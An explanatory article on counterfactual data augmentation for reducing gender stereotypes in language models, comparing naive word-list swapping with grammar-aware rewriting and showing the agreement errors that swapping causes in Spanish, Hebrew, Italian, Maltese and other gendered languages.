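# Swapping gendered words versus grammar-aware rewriting when debiasing text for language models

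## Gender bias in training text and gender agreement in grammar

Counterfactual data augmentation is a way to reduce gender stereotypes in a language model by changing its training text. For each sentence that mentions a person of one gender, a program adds a copy in which that person has the other gender, and the model trains on both. Naive swapping makes the copy by replacing each gendered word with its partner from a fixed list of pairs (he and she, son and daughter) and changing nothing else. Grammar-aware rewriting reverses the gender of a word for a person, then changes every word that has to agree with it. The two methods give nearly the same results in English but not in Spanish, Hebrew or Maltese, because in those languages the words around a noun change form to match its gender.

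### How a stereotype gets from text into a model

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, given the words so far. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator".

The simplest models get these probabilities by counting. Singh (2023) illustrates this in *N-Grams and Language Models* with a corpus (a body of training text) of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so "am" gets a probability of 2/3 after "I". Neural models use a very large set of internal numbers instead of a table of counts. Training adjusts these numbers step by step so that the words that actually come next in the corpus become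 more probable.

Perplexity measures how badly a model does at this, usually on text kept out of training. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first word of the test text, p₂ to the second and so on up to the Nth, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50, the same as if it picked at random among fifty words.

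This procedure does not separate facts about language from facts about who holds which job. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, point out that fewer women than men work in engineering, so sentences like "he is an engineer" tend to outnumber the same sentences with "she". Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences that begin "He is an" and 1,000 that begin "She is an", and "engineer" comes next in 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. A model that predicts by counting will give "engineer" a probability of 9% after "He is an" and 1% after "She is an". The trouble is that these probabilities describe the corpus accurately, so a model that ignored the difference would predict the corpus less well.

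Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, found that gender bias grew during training on unaltered text as the prediction error fell. In one of their examples, the log probability of "doctor" was −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a", while for "nurse" it was −8.99 and −8.97. The gaps are small (about 5% and 2% in probability), but both match gender stereotypes. They don't arise because "she" is rarer than "he", since each probability is calculated with the pronoun already given.

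*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) sampled Dolma, the mostly English corpus behind the open language model OLMo, and counted male and female words in sentences that mention any of 220 occupations. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words, led by homemaker (85% female). The study then had the model continue neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". On a scale where 0 is an even split between the genders and 0.5 is entirely one gender, architecture and engineering scored 0.31 in the corpus and 0.38 in the model's output, or roughly 81% and 88% male. So the model added to the imbalance in the corpus. This is a correlation in one model, and nobody tested it by retraining OLMo on a balanced corpus, but it held across different prompts and settings.

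The later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers, can make the model write about women more often across occupations without changing how the occupations rank. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked successive versions of the newer OLMo 3 for short stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. Compared with the version before these stages, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the next and 3.14 times after the last. Yet with all versions pooled, the odds of a woman were still only 0.23 times as high for an engineer as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter.

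Even before the later training, OLMo 3 overrepresented women relative to their share of the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers first considered. How often a model writes about women is evidently a separate problem from which jobs it gives them. Counterfactual data augmentation targets the link between gender and job.

### Adding the reversed sentence

Lu and colleagues gave the method its name and a compact definition. Let D be the training data and c an operation that reverses gender in a sentence. The augmented data then consist of D together with c(x) for every sentence x in D. If the task comes with correct answers attached, the copy keeps the answer of the original. Plain language modelling has no such answers, so the sentence alone is enough. A worked pair:

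- Original: He is an engineer.
- Added copy: She is an engineer.

In the invented corpus above, the 90 sentences about male engineers produce 90 female copies, and the 10 about female engineers produce 10 male copies. Each pronoun now appears in 2,000 sentences and is followed by "engineer" in 100 of them, so the probability of "engineer" is 5% after either pronoun. The result would be balanced whatever the original skew, and nothing has to be removed from the corpus.

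The same goes for less obvious associations. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) gives the example "My son plays with a car", which becomes "My daughter plays with a car". Nobody has to decide beforehand that cars are a stereotyped toy. However, the method can double the size of the training set, and someone has to compile the word pairs. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes both the usual two-sided version and a one-sided version, in which the model trains further on the reversed copies alone.

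All of this assumes that c(x) is a proper sentence, which Lu and colleagues made an explicit condition. In English, swapping words from a list mostly meets this condition, with a few awkward exceptions such as "her", which can correspond to "him" or "his".

### Gender agreement

English is an easy case because so few of its words show gender. "The German engineer is very skilled" can describe a man or a woman without any change at all. In Spanish the speaker has to choose, and has to make the same choice several times over. Zmigrod and colleagues give this pair:

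| English | Of a man | Of a woman | Changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | El | **La** | yes |
| engineer | ingeniero | **ingeniera** | yes |
| German | alemán | **alemana** | yes |
| is | es | es | no |
| very | muy | muy | no |
| skilled | experto | **experta** | yes |

Four of the six words change. The verb "es" stays the same because Spanish verbs of this kind mark person, number and tense but not gender, and "muy" stays the same because it is an adverb with only one form.

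In gender agreement, articles, adjectives and some other words take the gender of the noun they go with. Linguists define a gender system by this agreement. According to Corbett, in *Number of Genders*, a language has genders only if different types of noun require different agreement, so the evidence has to come from outside the nouns themselves. For example, "ingeniera" goes with "la" and "alemana", while "ingeniero" goes with "el" and "alemán". The -a at the end of "ingeniera" would not be enough evidence on its own.

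If a word list pairs "ingeniero" with "ingeniera", naive swapping turns "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" into "El ingeniera alemán es muy experto". A Spanish speaker would notice the mistake at once, because the noun is now feminine but "El", "alemán" and "experto" are still masculine.

Which words have to change depends on the language. Hebrew verbs carry gender, so the verb changes along with the noun, while the article *ha-* stays the same. "The engineer writes" is *ha-mehandes kotev* for a man and *ha-mehandeset kotevet* for a woman. In Spanish, the article changes along with the noun and the verb stays the same, so "el ingeniero escribe" becomes "la ingeniera escribe". Rules written for Spanish would therefore leave errors in Hebrew.

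### The gender of a noun and the gender of a person

Adding "el" and "la" to the list of pairs would not fix even the article, because Spanish nouns for things have gender too. The word for table is feminine ("la mesa") and the word for book is masculine ("el libro"), so a program that swapped every article would produce "el mesa" and "la libro". Stańczak and Augenstein distinguish grammatical gender, the class a noun belongs to, from referential gender, the gender of the person a word refers to. The word "mesa" has only grammatical gender, while "ingeniera" (a female engineer) has both, and in this case they match.

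A noun's grammatical gender does not always match the gender of the person it refers to. In Spanish, "la persona" (the person) is feminine even when the person is a man. Many languages also use a masculine generic, a masculine form for people of mixed or unknown gender. For example, "los doctores" (the doctors) can mean a group of male doctors or doctors in general.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model, label the nouns and pronouns in samples from four Spanish corpora of parliamentary debates, web pages and news. Only about 8 to 19% of these words referred to people. Masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by between 1.1 and 1.5 to one over all nouns and pronouns, but by between about 4 and 6 to one among the words for people.

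The labelling was right for 89% of the words in a hand-checked set of 100 sentences, so labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain a ratio of that size. It is less clear what the ratio measures, because the researchers deliberately counted masculine generics as masculine, reasoning that the convention itself makes women less visible. Some words counted as masculine therefore refer to mixed groups. Words like "persona" shift the ratio in the other direction, but they made up only 5.8% of the words for people.

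A program that rewrites a corpus needs to find the nouns for people and leave nouns for objects, such as tables, unchanged. The literature calls nouns for people animate nouns, though in ordinary linguistics the term also covers animals such as dogs. Zmigrod and colleagues counted a noun as animate if WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, lists it under "person". Such a lookup can't settle every case, because some nouns have more than one meaning. The Spanish noun "alemán" can mean a German man or the German language, and only the first meaning has a feminine counterpart.

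Three more terms describe what happens to the words once the program has found the noun:

- The **lemma** of a word is its dictionary form. The lemma of "expertas" is "experto", and the lemma of "es" is "ser" (to be).
- A **morphosyntactic tag** lists the grammatical features of the form in the sentence. "Ingeniero" has the tag masculine singular. "Es" has indicative, present and singular, with no entry for gender, which is why there is nothing in it to reverse.
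- **Reinflection** produces the form that fits a new tag. Given the lemma "experto" and the tag feminine plural, it should return "expertas".

Together these let a program change one feature and hold the others fixed. To turn "Los ingenieros son expertos" (the engineers are skilled) into a sentence about women, it changes masculine to feminine in the tags of the article, noun and adjective, keeps the plural, and reinflects the words to get "Las ingenieras son expertas". The difficult part is working out which tags have to change.

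### What correcting the grammar might achieve

Correcting the grammar requires a more complex system than a word list. Does the correction reduce bias more than naive swapping does, keep the text more fluent, both, or neither?

Fluency seems to matter because a model that trains on phrases like "El ingeniera alemán" will come to treat them as more probable, but it isn't clear how much damage this does in practice. In the Maltese experiments in *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025), applying a gender word list changed only 17.4% of the sentences, though some grammatical errors remained afterwards. A modest share of faulty sentences may well do a model little harm.

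Grammatical training text does not guarantee a fluent model either. Parihar and colleagues note that counterfactual data augmentation often makes models worse at language modelling, even though they work on English, which has little gender agreement. They attribute this to copies that are too simple and too unlike real text. Lu and colleagues had already observed that testing on the unaltered corpus necessarily puts a model trained on altered text at a disadvantage. If so, even flawless rewriting would raise perplexity somewhat.

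Grammar-aware rewriting may also reduce bias more than naive swapping does. A model that is to treat male and female engineers alike has to make "la ingeniera alemana" about as probable as "el ingeniero alemán". Naive swapping changes the noun but leaves the article and adjective masculine ("el ingeniera alemán"), so it adds few new examples of the complete feminine phrase and could fail to reduce the bias. However, if the noun alone carries most of the association with a job, a few wrong endings nearby might make little difference.

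Perplexity alone can't distinguish between these possibilities because it averages over every word in a text, and agreement errors affect only a few of them. A model could get noticeably worse at Spanish gender agreement while its perplexity barely changed. A more sensitive test compares the probability of a correct phrase with that of the same phrase containing an agreement error.

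## Swapping gendered words from a list in English

Naive swapping starts with a compiled list of word pairs. It replaces each listed word in the corpus with its partner, then either adds the altered text to the corpus or puts it in place of the original. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) gives an example in which changing two words is enough to turn "She is a mother of two kids and works as a software engineer" into "He is a father of two kids and works as a software engineer".

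### The list of pairs

Lu and colleagues picked their word pairs by hand. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) counts 124 pairs, ranging from "he" and "she" to "boars" and "sows".

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) developed the same method independently in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. To build their word list, they paid online workers to mark phrases in a corpus as male, female or neither, and to rewrite the gendered ones for the other gender. A program then compared the original and rewritten phrases to extract rules such as "mother" to "father". When workers disagreed, they usually kept the most frequent answer.

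Someone still has to decide which words count as gendered. Lu and colleagues paired "manager" with "manageress", and Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this preserves a male reading of "manager", a word that has become neutral. The pair also produces bad sentences, turning "She is a manager" into "He is a manageress". *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) includes what looks like the same list, with this pair still in it.

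Other words, such as "uterus", have no partner. Swapping the gendered words around them can produce sentences like "he has hot flashes because of menopause", an example from the survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024). A list of pairs also leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

### Finding and replacing the words

*Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (2023) describes a simple search that checks each sentence for each pair of words and, if it finds either word, replaces it with the other. The replacements have to happen all at once, because a program that first changes every "men" to "women" and then every "women" to "men" will turn "men and women" into "men and men".

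Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, avoid this by making all replacements in a single pass. They use a word list for a newer purpose, reversing the gender in a model's own answers while training it to serve men and women equally well. Their program leaves quotations, code and web addresses unchanged.

Pronouns are harder, because the male and female forms don't line up one to one:

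| Use | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | he | she |
| Object | him | her |
| Before a noun | his | her |
| On its own | his | hers |

"Her" can become "him" or "his", and "his" can become "her" or "hers". Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example "her teacher was proud of her". A list with only one partner for "her" turns this into either "him teacher was proud of him" or "his teacher was proud of his".

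Lu et al. and Zhao et al. both solve this with part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role. The first "her" is tagged as a possessive and becomes "his", while the second is tagged as a personal pronoun and becomes "him".

Demir and colleagues look at the neighbouring words instead. Their program changes "her" to "him" after verbs such as "gave" or before words such as "tomorrow", and to "his" everywhere else. They accept that this will fail on some rare constructions. They rejected using a large language model because running it on every answer during training would be expensive, and because it might change other demographic details. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), however, a language model chooses the best-fitting replacement from a list of candidates.

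### Keeping, discarding or replacing the original

Two-sided swapping keeps the original sentences along with the swapped copies, while one-sided swapping keeps only the copies and can overcorrect. The invented corpus from the previous section has 90 sentences about male engineers and 10 about female ones. The swapped copies reverse those numbers, so a model trained only on them would learn the opposite stereotype. One-sided swapping therefore depends on the model having already learned from ordinary text, and on the extra training stopping at about the right point.

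In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested swapping on BERT and ALBERT, two models that learn by filling in missing words. One-sided swapping changed their bias measures more than two-sided swapping did, but sometimes pushed them past zero. The difference may partly reflect how the models were trained, because the researchers applied one-sided swapping to already trained models but trained new ones from scratch for two-sided swapping.

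For the two-sided version, they measured how closely a model's tendency to link "she" to an occupation followed the real share of women in that occupation. The correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.25 in the large BERT model and from 0.50 to 0.12 in the large ALBERT model, while accuracy on the same task fell by about one percentage point. On another test, in which the models identified people's occupations from online biographies, the link with gender did not weaken.

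Two-sided swapping also produces strange text. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that almost every word in the doubled corpus will occur an even number of times, and that its vocabulary will be unusually small for its length. They proposed swapping words in place, a method they call counterfactual data substitution. For each document, the program either swaps all the listed words or leaves the document unchanged, with equal probability. Working on whole documents prevents a person from changing gender partway through.

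In the engineer example, in-place swapping would leave about 50 male and 50 female engineers and keep the corpus the same size. But the balance holds only on average. An occupation that appears in four documents, each about one person, has a one in sixteen chance of ending up with four men.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared swapping in place with duplication on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside many language systems. Swapping in place gave lower bias in 80% of cases, excluding one test on which the two approaches tied, but many of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The stronger argument for swapping in place is probably that training is faster because the corpus stays its original size.

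### People with names

Replacing every listed word turns "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". To prevent this, Lu and colleagues don't swap a gendered word if it refers to someone named in the text. If "she" and "the queen" refer to Elizabeth, who is named earlier in the passage, both stay unchanged. This method requires information about which expressions refer to the same person, which they took from labels that came with one of their datasets.

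Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that this exception could strengthen bias. They give the example of a text about Tom that goes on, "He is a successful and powerful executive." Because "he" refers to Tom, the copy is identical to the original, and the stereotype appears twice in the training text. This can strengthen bias when texts name men more often than women, though duplication alone wouldn't, since the rest of the corpus doubles too. Suppose a corpus has 10 sentences about named male executives and 10 about unnamed female ones. The program adds unchanged copies of the first 10 and copies of the other 10 rewritten to be about men, so the corpus ends up with 30 sentences about male executives and 10 about female ones.

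Zhao and colleagues replaced names with placeholders, so "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". This keeps the sentence consistent but removes all names from the training text.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues instead swap the names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent male and female first names from US Social Security records and gave each a fixed partner. Partners have to be similar in two respects:

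- **How common they are.** If "James" became "Sybil", a rare name would suddenly turn up in a great many male contexts and would act as a new marker of them.
- **How strongly they indicate gender.** "Taylor" can be a man or a woman, so changing "Taylor" to "John" would often leave a man as a man.

A standard matching algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the smallest total difference. Some names are also ordinary words ("Rose", "Mark"), so the program uses software that recognises names in context.

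Webster and colleagues' results suggest that names need separate treatment. They had BERT complete sentences about people and counted the completions that depended significantly on gender. Swapping ordinary gendered words cut the average number of such completions per template from 1.0 to 0.1 when the sentence used a phrase like "the poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 when it used a first name.

They then swapped only names beginning with A to M. For those names, the count fell from 3.9 to 2.6 when the new name always had the opposite gender, and to 1.2 when its gender was random. Random replacement also lowered the count for names from N to Z, which the program had not changed, from 2.5 to 2.0. A list may therefore help somewhat with words that aren't on it.

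### Lu and colleagues' comparison of 2018

Lu and colleagues compared two versions of swapping, which they called interventions. The naive intervention swaps every listed word. The "grammar" intervention leaves words that refer to named people unchanged, and uses part-of-speech tags to choose between "him" and "his".

The "grammar" intervention is a refined form of word swapping, not grammar-aware rewriting. Its name is misleading for anyone who works on other languages, because it does nothing about gender agreement. It has no step that would change "alemán" to "alemana" after a program had changed "ingeniero" to "ingeniera".

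They tested both versions on a small recurrent network, a type of language model that reads text one word at a time and that transformers have largely replaced. They trained it on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They report that it has 36,718 sentences, about 7,579 of which contain a gendered word. These "sentences" are apparently lines of the file, since PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.wikitext2* lists 36,718 as the file's number of lines. A line can hold a whole paragraph.

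To measure bias, they took openings such as "He is a" and "The man is a" and used the naive intervention to make the female versions. They then compared how probable the model found each occupation after the two:

bias = average over occupations of | average over openings of ( ln P(occupation | male opening) − ln P(occupation | female opening) ) |

A score of zero means that the gender of the opening makes no difference on average.

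| Training text | Perplexity | Bias score | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.39 | 0.054 | – |
| With naive copies | 83.63 | 0.008 | −85% |
| With "grammar" copies | 84.03 | 0.029 | −46% |

Scores this small can be read almost directly as percentages. Before swapping, an occupation's probability typically differed by about 5% between the male and female openings. The difference fell to less than 1% after naive swapping and to about 3% after the "grammar" version.

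The cruder method did better on both measures. Lu and colleagues expected it to do well on bias because they had built the test with naive swapping. The test measures whether the model's predictions change when "he" becomes "she", and naive copies train the model on that same change throughout the corpus. The "grammar" version leaves out every passage about a named person, and an encyclopedia probably has many of those. The test openings contain no names and no "her", so handling these correctly does not improve the "grammar" version's score.

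Lu and colleagues speculate that the naive version's advantage in perplexity was a small random effect of the small dataset. That seems likely, because the two figures differ by less than half a percent, and they report a single number for each with no margin of error. The result is weak evidence that faulty pronouns do no harm, and it doesn't show that they help.

Both versions did far less damage to the model than the main alternative at the time, removing gender directly from its word embeddings, which cut the bias score to 0.015 but raised perplexity to 1,128.

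Lu and colleagues also tested the "grammar" version on coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. They measured bias as the difference between the scores a system gives to linking an occupation with "he" and with "she", so these numbers aren't comparable with those above. In one system, bias fell from 3.00 to 1.03 while accuracy (F1, out of 100) rose from 67.20 to 67.40. In another, bias fell from 2.95 to 0.93 and accuracy from 69.10 to 69.02. They did not report results for the naive version on this task.

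Zhao and colleagues got a similar result with a different test. They wrote sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations, and measured how much more accurate a system was when the right answer fit the stereotype than when it didn't. On the harder type of sentence, the gap for a neural system was 26.6 points. It fell to 21.3 after they replaced names with placeholders, to 5.9 when they also added swapped copies, and to 1.1 when they used debiased word embeddings as well. Accuracy on an ordinary benchmark fell from 67.7 to 66.3.

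### Whether the naive version's advantage holds up

Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the same two interventions on word embeddings from two much larger English corpora, Gigaword (news) and Wikipedia. Their tests check whether words for one subject are closer to male words, and words for another subject closer to female words. Zero means no bias, and a negative score means that the stereotype has reversed. All the figures below are for duplicated corpora:

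| Corpus and test | Untreated | Naive | "Grammar" | Paired names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword: art and maths | 1.32 | 0.67 | 1.16 | −0.49 |
| Gigaword: arts and sciences | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1.46 | 0.34 |
| Gigaword: career and family | 1.74 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.45 |
| Wikipedia: art and maths | 1.64 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| Wikipedia: arts and sciences | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| Wikipedia: career and family | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 1.65 |

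The naive version was clearly better than the "grammar" version on two of the Gigaword tests. On Wikipedia, the "grammar" version was slightly better on all three, but neither had much effect. The large advantage that Lu and colleagues found for naive swapping evidently depends on the corpus and the test. Neither version helped much on the career and family test, as expected, because that test represents gender by first names.

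Pairing names gave the lowest score in five of the six rows. It also weakened a subtler form of bias, in which words such as "football" and "business" can end up close together merely because both occur near male words. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues combined paired names with in-place swapping, a measure of how neatly such words cluster by gender fell by 58% on Gigaword and 39% on Wikipedia. But on Wikipedia, a classifier could still recover the original gender association of 88.9% of the most biased words.

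The very small loss of fluency found in 2018 hasn't been replicated everywhere either. When Parihar and colleagues trained BERT further on swapped news commentary, the share of cases in which it preferred a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one fell from 79.9% to 68.4%. For GPT-2, an early transformer that predicts the next word, it fell from 77.5% to 69.6%. Further training alone can't explain these drops, because both models lost much less when a larger language model had first rewritten the swapped sentences to be more natural.

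## Errors that swapping makes in languages with gender agreement

In English, swapping gendered words mostly causes errors with pronouns and names. In languages with gender agreement, it also causes agreement errors in the surrounding words, and even a grammatically correct copy can mean something else.

### Words that keep the old gender

Naive swapping from male to female leaves the words in bold below in the wrong gender:

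| Fault | Language | After swapping | Correct | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Spanish | **El** ingeniera escribe | La ingeniera escribe | The engineer writes |
| Adjective | Arabic | ukhtuk **al-kabir** | ukhtuk al-kabira | Your big sister |
| Participle | Italian | Lei è **nato** a Mumbai | Lei è nata a Mumbai | She was born in Mumbai |
| Verb | Maltese | Hi **jaħdem** bħala tabiba | Hi taħdem bħala tabiba | She works as a doctor |
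| Pronoun | Spanish | A mi hermana **lo** veo mucho | A mi hermana la veo mucho | I see my sister a lot |
| Second noun | Spanish | Es ingeniera y **escritor** | Es ingeniera y escritora | She is an engineer and writer |

The Arabic example adapts a sentence from *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, 2021), a collection of subtitles that linguists rewrote for the other gender. The Italian one adapts a sentence from *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020), which did something similar with TED talks.

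The last row is also a problem for more careful programs, because two nouns joined by "and" don't normally need the same gender, as Zmigrod and colleagues point out. Only the meaning of the sentence shows that the engineer and the writer are one person. Adding "escritor" to the list would fix this sentence, but no list has every job title. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020) uses the German sentence "Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau, hatte einen guten Arbeitstag" (my mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work). If the list has "Mutter" but not "Feuerwehrfrau", the copy begins "Meine Vater, die Feuerwehrfrau", which makes the father a female firefighter and leaves "my" in the feminine form. The correct version begins "Mein Vater, der Feuerwehrmann".

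Some sentences mark gender only on words that a list of nouns and pronouns would miss. A woman can say in Italian "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai" (I was born and brought up in Mumbai), where only the two participles show her gender. The program introduces no error here, but it also fails to make a gender-swapped copy. *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2022) makes a related criticism of tests for gender bias in translation: most look at a few nouns for occupations, although gender agreement links chains of many kinds of words.

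The obvious repair is to put adjectives, participles and pronouns on the list as well. But whether these words should change often depends on the sentence. Jain, Popovic and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Gender Augmented Data for NLP*, worked out rules for short Spanish sentences:

- "Estoy cansado" (I am tired) becomes "estoy cansada", but the participle in "he enviado" (I have sent) stays the same whoever is speaking.
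- "Lo veo" (I see him) becomes "la veo", but "lo siento" (I'm sorry) has to stay, since "la siento" would mean "I feel her".
- "Correcto" has a feminine form, but "interesante" doesn't.

In German, whether an adjective changes with the noun's gender can depend on the article before it. *Test Suites Task* (2023) gives the pair "der gute Freund" and "die gute Freundin" (the good friend), in which "gute" stays the same. With "a" instead of "the", the adjective changes, so "ein guter Freund" becomes "eine gute Freundin". A longer swap list that included such adjectives would therefore fix some missed changes but also change some adjectives that should stay the same.

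### Missing and merged pairs

Lists of gendered word pairs for other languages often start as translations of an English list, but some English words have no equivalent. *From Measurement to Mitigation* found none in Maltese for "brideprice" or "toque". It also dropped duplicates created by translation, such as when "gal" and "chick" both became "tfajla".

If a pair is missing from the translated list, some sentences get no copy or only a partly reversed one. A merged pair can be worse, because when two English words with different male partners share one translation, that translation has two possible replacements and the list doesn't indicate which to use.

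A masculine and a feminine form can also share a spelling within one language. The Italian word "signore" can mean "gentleman" or, as the plural of "signora", "ladies". A program that always changes "signore" to "signora" will change "ladies" to "lady" where the word is plural.

A program also cannot reliably work out missing gendered pairs from word endings. Alhafni and colleagues note that the Arabic word for caliph, *khalifa*, is masculine despite its feminine ending. Other pairs, such as *abi* (my dad) and *ummi* (my mom), have different stems.

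### Copies with correct grammar and the wrong meaning

A program could get every ending right and still change a sentence's meaning. "El alemán es difícil" can mean that the German language is difficult, but its gender-reversed copy, "La alemana es difícil", means that the German woman is difficult. Zmigrod and colleagues could not separate the two meanings of "alemán" without further annotation.

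French has the same problem with "distributeur", which can be a person who distributes goods or a machine that dispenses them. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, built a database of over 16,000 French nouns for people, but found that many of them did not refer to people in a given text. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge from context whether each noun referred to a person. Its agreement with human labels was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 between two human annotators. So this kind of ambiguity looks largely solvable, though it means running a language model over the corpus.

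Masculine generics are harder because they do refer to people. Doyen and Todirascu give the example "Les étudiants ont participé à l'atelier" (the students took part in the workshop), where the students may be men and women. The feminine copy, "Les étudiantes ont participé à l'atelier", can only describe a group of women, so the swap narrows a possibly mixed group instead of reversing its gender. In general statements, this change can mislead. "Los ciudadanos pueden votar" (citizens can vote) becomes "Las ciudadanas pueden votar", which suggests that women's voting rights are somehow special.

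Such copies may still be useful. Doyen and Todirascu cite experiments in which French and German speakers tended to read masculine plurals as referring to men, even for jobs that people associate with women. If language models pick up the same tendency, extra sentences about groups of women may offset it. But anyone who wants only true statements in a corpus would still have to leave many of the original sentences unswapped.

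Rewriting masculine generics requires telling them apart from masculine nouns that refer to specific people. Doyen and Todirascu treated a masculine noun as specific if it followed a singular possessive or a word like "this" ("cet étudiant"), and they removed texts that contained names. These rules are useful but can't settle whether "les étudiants" means students in general or a particular group of young men. The researchers also put general questions in French to six language models. About 28% of the answers used masculine generics when the questions had none, and about 79% did when the questions contained them.

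Swapping can also give real people the wrong gender, as it does in English. One of Bentivogli and colleagues' Italian sentences describes the inventor Dean Kamen as "uno dei più grandi innovatori" (one of the greatest innovators). They also wrote a feminine version, "una delle più grandi innovatrici", as a deliberately wrong answer for testing translation systems. Its grammatical agreement is correct, but Kamen is a man. A program that reverses gender across a corpus would produce the same error.

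One response is to leave out such sentences. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test set for gender bias, rejects any copy that changes a historical person's gender, or whose meaning has changed so much that a pronoun no longer clearly refers to the same person. Most of its text comes from novels, where real people are less common. The pipeline in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* skips English sentences that contain a year from 1000 to 2029 or a word such as "president", "war" or "died". This filter blocks many harmless sentences, but it still missed a news item about a billionaire's plan to split California into six states, and the pipeline changed "he" to "she".

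### Why errors multiply

A noun-only list corrects one word per noun, however many other words depend on that noun. In the sentences below, the words in bold have to change:

| Sentence | Words | Must change | Nouns on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **El ingeniero alemán** es muy **experto** | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Tornava per incontrare un paio **delle sue** più **care amiche**, **queste signore anziane** | 13 | 7 | 2 |
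| **El nuevo ingeniero**, **nacido** en Sevilla y **conocido** por sus puentes, estaba tan **cansado** que un taxi **lo** llevó a casa | 21 | 7 | 1 |

The Italian sentence comes from Bentivogli and colleagues and is about a woman meeting "her dearest friends, these older women". The long Spanish sentence is invented and means "The new engineer, born in Seville and known for his bridges, was so tired that a taxi took him home." The list covers one word in four in the short Spanish sentence but only one in seven in the long one. In the long sentence, "un" has to stay masculine because it agrees with "taxi".

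Real sentences can be even longer. Zmigrod and colleagues collected Spanish and Hebrew test sentences containing nouns for people, and these averaged 37 words.

Even a much better program would often make mistakes in long chains of agreeing words. If it got each dependent word right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get 73% of sentences with three such words fully correct (0.9³) and 53% of sentences with six (0.9⁶). In practice, errors probably tend to occur together in the same sentence, which would make the drop less steep.

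For the same reason, error rates look much lower per word than per sentence, so a system that gets 98% of words right can still get many sentences wrong. Jain and colleagues applied their rules to Spanish subtitles of at most ten words and corrected a sample by hand. They had to change about 1.5% of the words, in about 6% of the sentences. In the Arabic subtitles described in *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (2022), only 9.7% of the words show the gender of the speaker or listener, but 54% of the sentences contain at least one such word.

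### Auditing a swapped corpus

A few hundred sentences are enough for a useful estimate of the error rate. The first step is to draw a random sample from the sentences that the program altered. Including unaltered sentences would dilute the result, since most of them contain nothing to get wrong. Finding sentences that the program should have altered requires a separate sample of the unaltered ones.

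A native speaker then writes the correct reversed version of each original, changing the forms of words or replacing them but never adding or removing any. Alhafni and colleagues gave their annotators this rule. Because the two versions line up word by word, a program can mark every word that differs between them as one that had to change.

A second person should do the same independently, because someone working alone would probably miss some faults and make the corpus look better than it is. When two linguists reversed the gender-marked words in Bentivogli and colleagues' sentences, they disagreed on about 11% of them, and every disagreement came from an oversight.

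Two numbers then describe the program's changes:

precision = correct changes ÷ all changes the program made

recall = correct changes ÷ all changes it should have made

The program should have changed 18 words in the three sentences in the table above. Using a noun-only list, it changed four of them, all correctly, so its precision was 100% and its recall was 4/18, or 22%. If it had also changed "un taxi" to "una taxi", its precision would have fallen to 4/5, or 80%, and its recall would have stayed the same.

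Anyone auditing the output has to state whether they count the swapped nouns themselves. Zmigrod and colleagues left them out because the program is given those changes, and they wanted to measure how it handles the other words. With the swapped nouns excluded, a noun-only list has a recall of zero because it changes nothing else.

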